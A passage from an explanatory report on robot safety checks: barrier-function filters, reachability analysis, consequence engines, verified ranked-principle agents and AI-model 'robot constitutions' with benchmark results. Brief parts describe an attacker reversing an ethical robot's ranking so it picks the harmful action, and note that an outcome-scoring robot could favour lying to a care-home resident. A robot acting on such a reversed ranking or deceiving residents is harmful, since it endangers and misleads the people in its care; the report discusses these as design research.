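The distance condition either permits a command or rejects it. A *control barrier function* can instead adjust a command by just enough to keep the robot safe. Designers first choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum of 30 centimetres. They then require that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

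where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number they choose. The function qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one available command that satisfies this inequality. The robot may approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach, and at the boundary it may not go any further.

If α is 1 per second and the robot is 70 centimetres from a wall, *h* is 0.4 metres and the robot may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. If the planner's command is 0.6 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.4. In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, explains that the guarantee covers every path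 the robot's modelled dynamics can produce, as long as the robot starts inside the safe region.

The wall example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. For a robot that needs time to brake, designers can also subtract the braking distance, using *h* = distance − *v*²/(2*b*). Full braking towards a stationary obstacle then keeps *h* constant, so a permissible command always exists. The stopping-distance proof uses the same reasoning in another form.

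Like that proof, the inequality depends on how often the robot checks. It must be true at every instant, but a computer sets a command and keeps it until the next update. Suppose α is 2 per second and the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall. The robot may then drive at 2 metres per second, which is fine if the filter lowers the speed a tenth of a second later. If the next update comes after a full second, the robot has already hit the wall. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses such a filter for humanoid robots that reposition themselves around a robot that a person steers. The filter keeps each command for a fixed period and treats the steered robot as stationary during that period. The paper therefore describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

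*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a user repeatedly steered a real humanoid's right hand towards an obstacle. One parameter of the filter sets how much it allows for disturbances. With this parameter at 30, the filter changed the motion and prevented a collision in all four runs. At 50, *h* fell below zero in all three trials, and the shapes that represent the hand and the obstacle in the software overlapped by up to 8 centimetres. The filter works on real hardware, but only with a suitable parameter value, and four successful runs are little evidence that 30 would suffice for other movements.

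Robots also have to touch some things on purpose. The humanoid in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) uses a camera on its body to find what it must avoid, and the filter leaves out the target that the operator selects. This solves a problem the runway robot had with its lamps, but if the operator selects the wrong object, the filter no longer keeps the robot from hitting it.

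Many recent filters use a neural network in place of a hand-written *h*, because it is hard to write a formula for a crowded room seen through a camera. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains such a filter in simulation and runs it on a real wheeled robot, where each check takes 9.2 milliseconds. The filter reduced collisions with stationary and moving obstacles in most cases, though the robot sometimes slowed down so much in crowded areas that it ran out of time. These results are useful, but they don't prove that the filter is safe. As Wan and colleagues point out, a network that approximates a barrier function has the same guarantee only if somebody separately verifies that it satisfies the inequality, and the experiments with a well-known method of this kind did not include that step.

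### Reachability checks

A *reachability check* calculates every position the robot could occupy while carrying out a plan, and every position a person could occupy in the same period. The plan passes if the two sets never overlap at the same moment and the robot ends in a state where it can safely remain, usually a standstill. The stopping-distance formula is a simple case. With ten checks a second, the robot in the example can reach points up to 41 centimetres away before it stops, and the person can reach points up to 97.5 centimetres away. The two circles don't overlap if their centres are more than 1.38 metres apart.

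For a robot arm or a car, the sets have more complicated shapes, and computers can only approximate them. The approximation has to err on the large side, because the check could miss a collision if the set left out a reachable position. But each step of the calculation can enlarge the set further, until the check rejects safe plans. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early reachability methods for neural-network controllers often had large errors of this kind.

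Computing these sets while the robot drives can also take too long. Wan and colleagues describe one solution, which is to analyse a family of manoeuvres in advance, including how far the robot might stray from each. While driving, the robot then only has to find a manoeuvre whose set avoids the obstacles it detects. Every manoeuvre ends with the robot braking to a stop, so if the robot can't find a new one that meets this condition, it completes the last one that did.

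*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) puts a reachability check between a language model and two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a small robot car. The language model proposes tasks, but speed commands reach the robots only if they pass the check. The software represents the possible states as zonotopes, symmetrical flat-sided shapes that a computer can easily project forward in time. The researchers tested a clear path and a scenario in which a person moved through the workspace. They warn that their precautions don't amount to formal certification or guarantee safety outside the conditions they tested.

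A safety check for a robot arm has to cover the whole arm. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes a robot pressing a lift button on a wall, with little room for its forearm and elbow. The manufacturer's software moves the hand correctly on each reach, but the same motion can bring the elbow into the wall. The researchers' system therefore verified the motion of the whole arm before the robot moved. In the one trial reported, the robot pressed the button without a collision.

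Reachability can also help to build a barrier function. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with a neural network and tests the result on a real delivery robot among pedestrians. In one run, the barrier value briefly fell to zero or below, meaning the robot had left the region that the network classed as safe. It did not hit anyone, because the designers had included a physical buffer in the minimum distance, and the filter soon brought the robot back into the safe region. When the barrier is learned, this kind of buffer protects people while the network is wrong, so designers should choose its size as carefully as they train the network.

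### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are. If its laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door, the robot calculates a safe distance to the wall behind it. For limited vision, Mitsch and colleagues require the robot to be able to stop within the area it can see, but don't hold it responsible for anything that comes from outside that area. This principle makes sense for cars in separate lanes, but in a care home, a collision with somebody stepping out of a side room would count as that person's fault.

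Designers can do better by assuming that someone is about to emerge from wherever the robot's view ends. If a blind corner is 50 centimetres ahead, the formula limits the robot in the example to about 0.28 metres per second. That limit happens to be close to the 0.25 metres per second that the York team required of its delivery robots at blind corners.

The proofs also rely on assumptions about the brakes and the floor. If the designers considered only dry floors, the robot will leave too little stopping distance on a wet one, and the proof will not apply. A model monitor would detect the weak braking, but only after the robot had begun to brake. Designers therefore have to measure braking on the worst floor and with the heaviest load they intend to allow, or enable the robot to detect a slippery floor before it needs to stop.

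A robot can cause harm without colliding with anyone, for example by blocking an escape route, spilling hot soup or tripping somebody with a trailing sheet. A proof about distances covers none of these. It also does not distinguish a hard blow from the light touch of a robot that helps people dress.

Obeying the condition can cause an injury. The proof treats full braking as always safe, but a passenger on the edge of the seat may slide off when the chair brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian. If the designers limit braking to 0.5 m/s² and keep the example's other numbers, the chair needs 4.8 metres instead of 1.4. To need only about 1.5 metres, it would have to travel at 0.3 m/s.

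## Predicting consequences and testing them against formal rules

A robot can create a hazard even when it keeps a safe distance from everyone and its brakes and sensors work. For example, it might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, exposing the people in the kitchen to fumes. To block such a decision, a checker has to predict the action's outcome and test it against a rule.

In *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Voos and Ertle distinguish two kinds of risk from household robots. *Physical risk* comes from the robot's contact with its surroundings, such as a collision with a person. *Deliberative risk* comes from what the robot decides to do. A robot that slowly and gently brings someone the wrong medicine poses little physical risk but a large deliberative one.

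### Rating situations before they happen

*Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects* (Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues) describes software that assesses such risks while the robot is operating. Starting from the current situation, the software predicts the result of each available action and repeats this for several steps. It then compares every predicted situation with a list of "safety principles", such as the rule that plastic close to a heat source is hazardous. If a principle applies, the software gives the situation a risk value, and the planner looks for a way to its goal that avoids situations with unacceptable values.

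The risk value is severity multiplied by probability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the fumes have a severity of 0.4 and the bowl has a 50 per cent chance of melting, the risk is 0.2. One drawback of multiplying is that a 1 per cent chance of the worst possible accident scores 0.01, the same as a trivial mishap that is certain to happen. Designers who don't consider these equally bad need a separate limit for severe accidents.

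It is also hard to find the numbers. Voos and Ertle point out that calculating probabilities properly would take a huge number of experiments, and that people manage without them. Someone about to put a hand on a stove, without knowing whether it is on, would call the risk at least medium. Voos and Ertle therefore use *fuzzy logic*, which works with categories such as "small" and "large" and allows a value to belong partly to two of them. They give two rules for the medicine:

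- If the goal is to deliver a drug, the deliberative risk is large.
- If the goal is to deliver a drug and the robot is highly confident that it is holding the yellow box, the deliberative risk is small.

The second rule builds a validity check into a principle check, because the risk depends on how good the robot's information is. That validity check covers only the box, so the robot will rate a dangerous delivery as safe if somebody has put the wrong tablets in the yellow box. The first rule applies to every delivery, including those the second rule covers, so designers have to restrict it to cases where the robot has no further information.

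Ertle and colleagues also measure how many wrong decisions the robot could make before it reached a hazardous situation. For example, a robot standing in the kitchen doorway with the plastic bowl can go to the table or to the worktop beside the stove. At the worktop, it can put the bowl down there, put it on the stove, or carry it away. No single action from the doorway puts the bowl on the stove, so the robot has a safety margin of one action. If it chose at random, the chance of the bowl ending up on the stove after two actions would be 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six. The software assigns equal probability to every allowed action, so the result does not depend on the planner choosing well.

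A margin like this gives some protection against a bad planner, but only if the software's model includes the relevant changes. A bowl on a cold stove may look two steps away from danger until somebody turns on the wrong ring. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions.

### Where the safety principles come from

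In the doctoral thesis *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) calls cases like the bowl on the stove *object interaction hazards*, which arise when something the robot is handling interacts dangerously with something else nearby. According to Ertle, neither researchers nor the relevant standards had addressed these hazards at the time.

Listing these hazards object by object is impractical, because a home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs. If designers instead sort the objects by ten properties, such as "plastic", "hot" or "contains liquid", they have only 45 pairs of different properties to consider. General principles about properties also cover unlisted objects, as long as the robot can recognise their properties. That is often difficult, since a white plastic bowl looks much like a white ceramic one.

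Ertle and colleagues make the principles deliberately cautious. For example, the robot keeps all plastic away from the stove unless a specific exception applies, even though some plastics tolerate heat. A missing exception causes a false stop, whereas a missing entry in a list of dangerous objects would cause a missed hazard. The method only covers hazards that fall under a written principle. If the principles cover plastic and heat but not bleach and acidic cleaners, the robot may put those two cleaners together.

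Ertle accepts that such knowledge will probably be incomplete, and has studied how a robot could learn more from human demonstrations, using ironing and the safe stacking of objects as tests. But learning also creates a problem, because every exception weakens a safety principle. Ertle and colleagues would therefore allow changes only under specific circumstances, such as during a training phase or under supervision. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets a similar limit on machines that learn.

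### The consequence engine

Most of the checkers described so far can only block or limit what the planner proposes, which is not enough when the harm comes from the robot doing nothing. If a care-home resident is walking towards an open cellar hatch, a robot that stands still satisfies every rule about its own movements.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that can step in. Its *consequence engine* is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's normal controller. It contains a model of the surroundings, the robot and anyone nearby, and it works in a loop:

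1. It takes the current positions and directions of the robot and the person.
2. It simulates one possible action of the robot, together with what the person is likely to do meanwhile.
3. It scores the outcome for each of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. When it has done this for all the actions, a separate set of rules selects among them.

In the example Winfield and colleagues use to explain the scores, a person is about to walk into a hole.

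| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person, who does not fall in |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the selection rule, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a collision that an ordinary safety rule would forbid.

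Under this rule, if nothing can save the person, every action scores 10 for them, so the actions are "equally safe" and the robot protects itself, which seems sensible. But the rule also requires an action that wrecks the robot if it lowers the person's danger from 2 to 1. The rule relies completely on the scores. A low-speed collision may deserve a 4 for a healthy adult, but it could break a frail resident's hip.

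The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, with a second robot standing in for the person. The hole was a marked area of 60 by 60 centimetres that only the rescuing robot could detect. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in the half second between decisions. That was enough to test about 30 actions, simulating each for ten seconds. Simulating 30 seconds ahead would have cut the number of actions to ten, and a more detailed simulation would have reduced it further.

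In the first trial, the robot was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, another robot headed straight for the hole, and the rescuer intercepted it in every run. The rescuer's predictions were crude, since it assumed the other robot would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. This didn't matter much, because the rescuer updated its prediction every half second and the error shrank as the robots got closer.

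The rescuer got all positions from a camera system in the laboratory, and its simulator ran on a laptop. The researchers had programmed the map in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can choose well from predicted consequences when its information is good, but it provides little evidence about a robot that must find the hole with its own camera.

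### Two robots to rescue

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved both in three (9 per cent) and only one in 16, so it saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs. According to Gizmodo, it saved neither in the other 14.

The failures occurred because the rescuer changed course. It started towards one endangered robot, reran its simulation half a second later, found that the second robot now seemed at least as urgent, and turned. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes runs in which the rescuer could easily have reached one robot but kept switching between them until both had fallen in. Since the consequence engine did not store its previous decision, nothing discouraged it from switching. Rerunning the simulation so often had made the rescue of a single robot reliable by correcting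 errors in the predictions.

The successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so sometimes one appeared to be in danger slightly before the other. The rescuer then went to that one, and the problem became the same as in the second trial. If enough time remained, it saved the other as well.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is right for a rule such as "save the younger person", but less convincing as a reason to leave the robot without any rule. A robot that picks one of two people at random and stays with that choice treats both equally, and it would probably have saved somebody in many of the 14 runs where both fell in. Designers can implement this by having the robot switch only if the alternative is better by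 a clear margin. The size of the margin affects who gets help, as does having no margin at all.

### A controller with ranked laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in Bristol and Liverpool later built a controller whose choices are easier to inspect. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* describes its "ethical layer", which sits between the part of the robot that proposes tasks and the part that moves its limbs. The layer simulates each proposed task. If every task would leave a person in danger, a planning module adds new ones, such as walking to a point where the robot can intercept the person. A decision module then picks the best task, and a recorder logs the options, scores and reasoning.

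The decision module is a *belief-desire-intention agent*, a kind of program that makes decisions from explicit statements. Its beliefs are statements it currently treats as true, such as "the person is close to danger". Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Such an agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, looks for a rule whose conditions they satisfy, and carries out that rule. For the robotic chair, one rule might be to start driving if the goal is to reach the dining room and the agent believes that the passenger is seated and the belt is closed. Anyone who reads the log can see which belief led to which action. The Bristol and Liverpool agent needs no goals of its own, because it only ranks tasks that other modules propose.

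As a test set of principles, the researchers used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and added tie-breakers. They chose the laws because they are simple and well known, and do not recommend them for real robots. The agent applies these principles in order:

1. Keep the person away from danger.
2. Carry out the person's command.
3. Keep the robot away from danger.
4. If the person is already close to danger, prefer a short walk, because the robot might fall over. Otherwise, prefer to reach the interception point early, in case the predicted timing is wrong.

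A lower principle counts only if two tasks tie on all the higher ones. To prevent tiny differences from deciding everything, tasks tie if both are good enough. Suppose two tasks would leave the person at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the danger, and θ is the distance that counts as safe. The first task is better for the person only if

*d*₂ < θ and *d*₁ > *d*₂

If θ is 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the person 1.6 metres away ties with one that leaves them 3 metres away, and the person's command can decide between them. If the distances are 1.4 and 1.6 metres, the second task wins regardless of the person's command.

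The researchers tested this with two NAO humanoid robots, one of them playing the person. Without a command, the ethical robot avoided a dangerous object and went to a safe one. When the other robot ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it did. When the other robot walked towards danger, the ethical robot had five options: two objects to walk to and three interception points. Going to either object or to the furthest interception point would have let the other robot get too close to the danger. Of the two remaining points, the ethical robot chose the one that was safer for itself. Even when ordered to go elsewhere, it intercepted the other robot first and then carried out the order.

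Two features of the set-up made these rescues easier than real ones. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second and the "human" at 2, whereas people usually walk faster than service robots drive. The "human" also stopped when the robot came within half a metre. The robot then treated the danger as over and left. A real person might walk round the robot and carry on towards the danger.

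### What the model checker proved

Five demonstrations cover very few of the choices the decision module might face. The researchers therefore used a model checker on a model that their software extracted automatically from the module's Python code. It gave the agent every possible combination of inputs. For example, the first task might be better for the person than the second, or worse, or equally good, and the same goes for the command and for the robot's own safety. For each combination, the model checker tested whether the agent's choice satisfied three properties:

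- If the agent chooses a task, no alternative is better for the person.
- If an alternative would carry out the command better, it must be worse for the person.
- If an alternative would be safer for the robot, it must be worse for the person or for the command.

Bremner and colleagues write these in a logic where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". For two tasks *t*₁ and *t*₂, the first property is:

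□(B(*t*₁ is the current task) → ¬(*t*₂ is better for the person than *t*₁))

The paper's printed formula has the two tasks reversed, so it would forbid the agent to choose the task that is better for the person. This is probably a misprint, since the explanation in words is correct. But a model checker tests whatever formula it receives, so somebody has to make sure that the formula expresses the intended principle.

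With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the program after a week without a result. They also tried to prove that the agent always chooses some task, but the model checker quickly found a counterexample. The unrestricted inputs included cases where the first task was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, which left no best task.

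Such a circle can't occur if the comparisons come from real distances, so the researchers excluded it. The model checker then proved all the properties for three tasks, in a model with 1,708,076 states, taking roughly three days per property. The researchers argue that three tasks are enough because the planning module adds three. But in the rescue trial the robot compared five, including two proposed by its normal controller. The agent would probably behave correctly with five, since it compares them in pairs by the same rules, but the model checker did not prove this.

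The proofs also show only that the agent chooses correctly if its beliefs are true. They provide no evidence for those beliefs. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts "for the right reasons".

In the experiments, the robot predicted where the person was going by extending their direction of travel in a straight line and picking the nearest object. If a resident walks towards a window beside the cellar hatch, the robot may get in the way unnecessarily because it predicts that they are heading for the hatch. If the resident takes a curved path to the hatch, the robot may do nothing because it predicts that they are heading for the sofa. In both cases, the agent obeys its principles and the proof remains correct.

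Bremner and colleagues recall that in an earlier attempt to verify the 2014 robot, researchers had to rewrite its software in special languages and model it on a five-by-five grid. The probabilities they calculated were very different from those in the experiments, so the later team extracted its model automatically. Designers can also use a runtime monitor to check the assumptions behind a proof, much as ModelPlex does for the physics of braking.

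### When a robot may break a rule

Asimov's laws allow the robot to disobey an order in an emergency, and many ordinary rules need similar exceptions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. This report adds examples for the chair to the paper's examples for aircraft.

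| Layer | Contents | In an aircraft | In a robotic chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Fast control of movement | The autopilot | Brake when an obstacle is close |
| Rules | Explicit rules for normal situations | The rules of the air | Do not set off while the belt is open |
| Principles | Priorities for situations the rules don't fit | Airmanship | In a fire, getting the passenger out matters more than the belt |

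This division lets engineers verify each layer with a suitable method. They can analyse the reactions with control theory and check the rules with a model checker. The principles matter most when something unusual happens. Fisher and colleagues describe a drone that is about to crash. It can stay inside its permitted area and come down among people, or cross the boundary and come down where nobody lives. It should cross the boundary and inform air traffic control.

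The division also requires the chair to decide whether a situation is exceptional. A chair that may ignore the belt rule in a fire might also ignore it after mistaking smoke from burnt toast for a fire. This decision needs its own validity check, and the evidence required should depend on what the broken rule protects against. Driving slowly with an open belt is a modest risk compared with staying in a burning building, so a fire alarm might be enough evidence. A chair that could take the stairs in an emergency would need much better evidence, since a false alarm could kill the passenger.

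When a robot breaks a rule, investigators need to know why. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because its map has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds deliberately to avoid an accident. A speed record would not distinguish the two. The first car needs better information, while the second may need different principles or no change. The law doesn't always allow speeding to prevent harm. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even to save a life.

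Engineers also need regulators to add to today's standards, which are written for people and leave out what any sensible person would know. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with the way people get their licences. A pilot's examination tests knowledge of the rules, but not common sense or the desire to survive. Regulators have to spell out such things for software, including what the system must never do. They should also specify how much work the system must do, since an automated air traffic controller could otherwise prevent every collision by keeping all aircraft on the ground.

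### Advice from the nuclear industry

Regulators have helped write at least one set of principles for such systems. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper for RAIN, a British research programme on robots and AI in the nuclear industry. Three of its six authors worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator. The paper supplements existing standards and is aimed at developers of robots for hazardous places.

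Its central advice is to choose a decision-making method as one would choose a programming language for a safety-critical system, with ease of verification as a main criterion. Luckcuck and colleagues prefer explicit agents to machine learning for important decisions, and would use opaque methods only where necessary. They also want a separate checker, which they call a "governor", between a neural network and the motors.

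Several of their other recommendations address the gap between a correct choice and a true belief:

- For each task, developers should write down what must be true before the robot starts and what should be true when it finishes.
- The robot should monitor whether its map and other internal models still match its surroundings, and alert somebody if it can't correct them.
- If the robot contains unpredictable components, monitors that engineers have proved correct should enforce its safety limits during operation.
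- Robots should not continue learning after deployment unless this is absolutely necessary.

The white paper also recommends studying how experienced workers do a job safely before giving it to a robot, because their practice may differ from the written procedure. Developers can then test the robot's decision-making as an adviser before giving it control of the machine. A care home could do the same with the chair by letting it announce "ready to leave" for a few weeks while a carer decides whether it goes. Each disagreement would reveal either a mistake by the chair or an unwritten rule.

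Luckcuck and colleagues recommend letting people near a robot only after its developers have demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstances, including failures. A nuclear site can keep people out of the room until then, but the recommendation does not transfer to homes. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, and no one can demonstrate that this is harmless in every case. ISO 13482 instead requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which is more realistic for service robots.

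### Who ranks the principles

Asimov's laws rank safety above obedience, which becomes a problem when a resident wants to do something slightly risky. Suppose a woman in a care home decides to walk to the garden without her walking frame and orders the robot out of the way. Under the first law, the robot should keep blocking the door because she might fall, which many people would call imprisonment. Bremner and colleagues mention free will, privacy and dignity as values that a robot may have to respect, but their trial principles include none of these.

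The thresholds matter as much as the order of the principles, because they determine when a higher principle stops counting. If the robot accepts a 1 per cent chance of a fall, the resident's command decides and she gets to the garden, but with a threshold of 0.1 per cent she may never get there. A programmer who sets this number is making an ethical decision, even if it appears in the software as a technical setting. Bremner and colleagues point out that a higher threshold for danger to the robot makes it more likely to protect itself.

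Designers can combine principles in three main ways. A fixed order is the easiest to verify and explain, but without thresholds the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of freedom. A weighted score allows trade-offs, such as accepting a little more risk for much more independence. The Bristol group used a single score in earlier work and found it harder to understand and verify. The third way is to change the order with the situation, putting obedience first on an ordinary day but safety first in a fire. Bremner and colleagues cite earlier research that verified a hypothetical system of this kind. As with the three layers, its safety depends on recognising the situation correctly.

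Conflicts can also arise when different teams supply different parts of a robot. Bremner and colleagues describe a robot designed by Selmer Bringsjord and others to guard a prisoner of war. It has one module for prisoner care and another for self-defence. When the prisoner attacks, the self-defence module calls for violence and the care module forbids it, even though each may have passed its own tests. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore want the robot's basic software to detect such conflicts and either refuse to install contradictory modules or overrule one of them. A household robot could have the same problem if its medicine module requires waking someone for a tablet and its night module forbids entering the bedroom.

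Some principles don't fit a system that scores outcomes. Winfield's robot judges actions by their consequences. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that this was partly a practical choice, because a simulator can estimate consequences, while a robot that follows duties or virtues is much harder to build. One such duty is "Never lie to a resident". A simulator might well predict that a lie would get the resident to take her tablets, so scoring outcomes could favour the lie. Designers can rule out lying before any scoring, but the robot then needs a way to recognise a lie. One attempt to cover more of these cases is to have AI models apply principles written in ordinary language.

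Engineers know what the robot can measure, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk a resident may take. Regulators can set minimum requirements for everyone, such as a ban on leaving someone alone on a staircase. Ethicists can help make the principles consistent. Bremner and colleagues describe Michael and Susan Anderson's GENETH, a program that derives a principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases and can use that principle to explain its decisions. Within these limits, residents should have a say in the thresholds that affect their own freedom, just as they can decline other forms of care. Those settings shouldn't reduce the protection of visitors or other residents, who haven't agreed to them.

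In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield explains how work with Dieter Vanderelst led to serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A robot that can predict which action is best for a person can also find the worst one, and an attacker may only have to reverse a comparison in the robot's ranking of actions to make it choose that one. Winfield argues that people must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour, whether or not the robot contains ethical rules. In 2025, Winfield knew of no ethical robots in real-world use and expected none for some years.

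## Principles in ordinary language, applied by AI models

The rule "Do not put a soft toy on a hot stove" is easy to state in ordinary language but hard to write as a formula. A programmer would have to define "soft toy" in terms of camera pixels, choose a temperature for "hot", and decide whether a toy on the lid of a pan counts as being on the stove. The rule would also need exceptions, such as one for the stove in a child's play kitchen. Ertle's general properties, such as "plastic" and "hot", reduce the number of rules, but somebody still has to build a detector for each property.

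A *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text, can use a rule in ordinary language as written. It has learned from its training data what toys and stoves look like and that fabric burns. A designer can give it the rule, a camera image and the robot's proposed action, and ask whether the action breaks the rule.

The same kind of model has also made such checks necessary. The robotic chair makes a few kinds of decision that its designers can list, but a robot run by a language model accepts almost any instruction, and nobody can write a formula in advance for every object that a resident might ask it to move. *LEASH* (2026), which proposes a safety layer for such robots, notes that GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok can now be connected to robots with little extra work, and that the safety of these robots has received much less attention than their abilities.

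### Robot constitutions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in March 2025, describes a way to produce the rules automatically. A *robot constitution* is a list of principles in ordinary language that an AI model applies to a robot's proposed actions. The researchers started with images of real places and hospital reports of injuries. AI models that generate text and images turned this material into situations where a robot could do something undesirable, and the researchers' software derived rules from such data. For instance, a report about a toddler who pulled a hot iron off a table might lead to the rule "do not leave a hot iron within a child's reach".

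Rules that come from single cases tend to be too blunt. "Never hand anyone a knife" would prevent a robot from helping a cook. The researchers therefore added an automatic amendment process to make the rules more nuanced. A model can look for a situation where a rule gives the wrong answer and then reword the rule to fit. The amended knife rule might allow the robot to hand a knife, handle first, to an adult who has asked for it.

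The model receives the constitution, the situation and the instruction, and decides whether the instruction is acceptable. If the model decides it is not, the robot refuses. The method comes from Constitutional AI, a technique for chatbots in which a model compares text with written principles.

The researchers tested this on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The main score is the share of verdicts that agree with people's, and the researchers report that amending the rules can increase it. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, better than human-written constitutions or no constitution. People who write rules by hand probably leave more out. The generated rules may also have had an advantage because they came from the same kinds of images and reports as the test.

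The model agreed with people on 84.3 per cent of instructions, but it still disagreed on nearly one in six. The figure doesn't show how many of those errors were unnecessary stops and how many were missed hazards, so a designer can't use it to judge how dangerous the errors are.

The length of a constitution also matters. A single rule such as "do not harm people" covers everything, but the model must work out how it applies in each case. A thousand specific rules give more guidance, but some will conflict, and a model may apply the wrong one. The researchers compared constitutions of many lengths to study this trade-off.

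They also argue that people can read and change a constitution. This is an advantage over the stopping-distance formula, which few care-home managers could criticise. A manager who reads "do not wake residents" can point out that a fire is an exception. But a readable rule doesn't make the verdicts predictable. If the manager adds "except in an emergency", the only way to find out what the model will treat as an emergency is to test it, whereas anyone can calculate the effect of changing a number in the formula.

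### Recognising danger and acting on it

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark, with harder questions. It uses reports from about 100 US emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, predict how the action would change the risk, and rate the severity after the action. Five people answered the same questions for each of the 319 written scenarios, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which the five disagreed too much.

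In another part of the test, the model receives a picture and one of the robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and must point to the objects the robot may lift. Pointing to an object that the limit rules out counts as a violation.

| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Recognise whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct, averaged over the same models |
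| Judge the effect of an action on the risk | 74% correct for top models |
| Rate the severity that remains after the action | 66% correct for top models |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at describing a dangerous scene than at judging how an action would change it, and checking an action against a principle depends on that judgement. They also did worse with videos than with text, by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. When Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by up to 0.75 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than a metre in that time.

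Some of these weaknesses were easy to reduce. Letting the models reason longer lowered the number of violations, especially for small models. The researchers also trained a robotics model on only 200 examples that listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and then gave an answer. After this training, the model had fewer violations than any other model, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

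All these models are now more than a year old. The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026 with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models, as Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced. It tests a model that supervises a robot instead of one that answers questions about pictures. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities:

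- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- withholding tasks from the model that moves the robot if they are infeasible or unlike anything in its training
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

The third and fourth are validity checks, so the benchmark tests both whether an action is acceptable and whether the robot knows enough to attempt it. Google's supervising model did better than its predecessor and other leading models on two other safety benchmarks, for following safety instructions and for detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume only after the area was clear.

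However, Google does not offer this as a safety function. The model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport, and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot maker who uses the model therefore still needs a conventional protective stop, such as a laser scanner that stops the drive.

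### Turning sentences into logic

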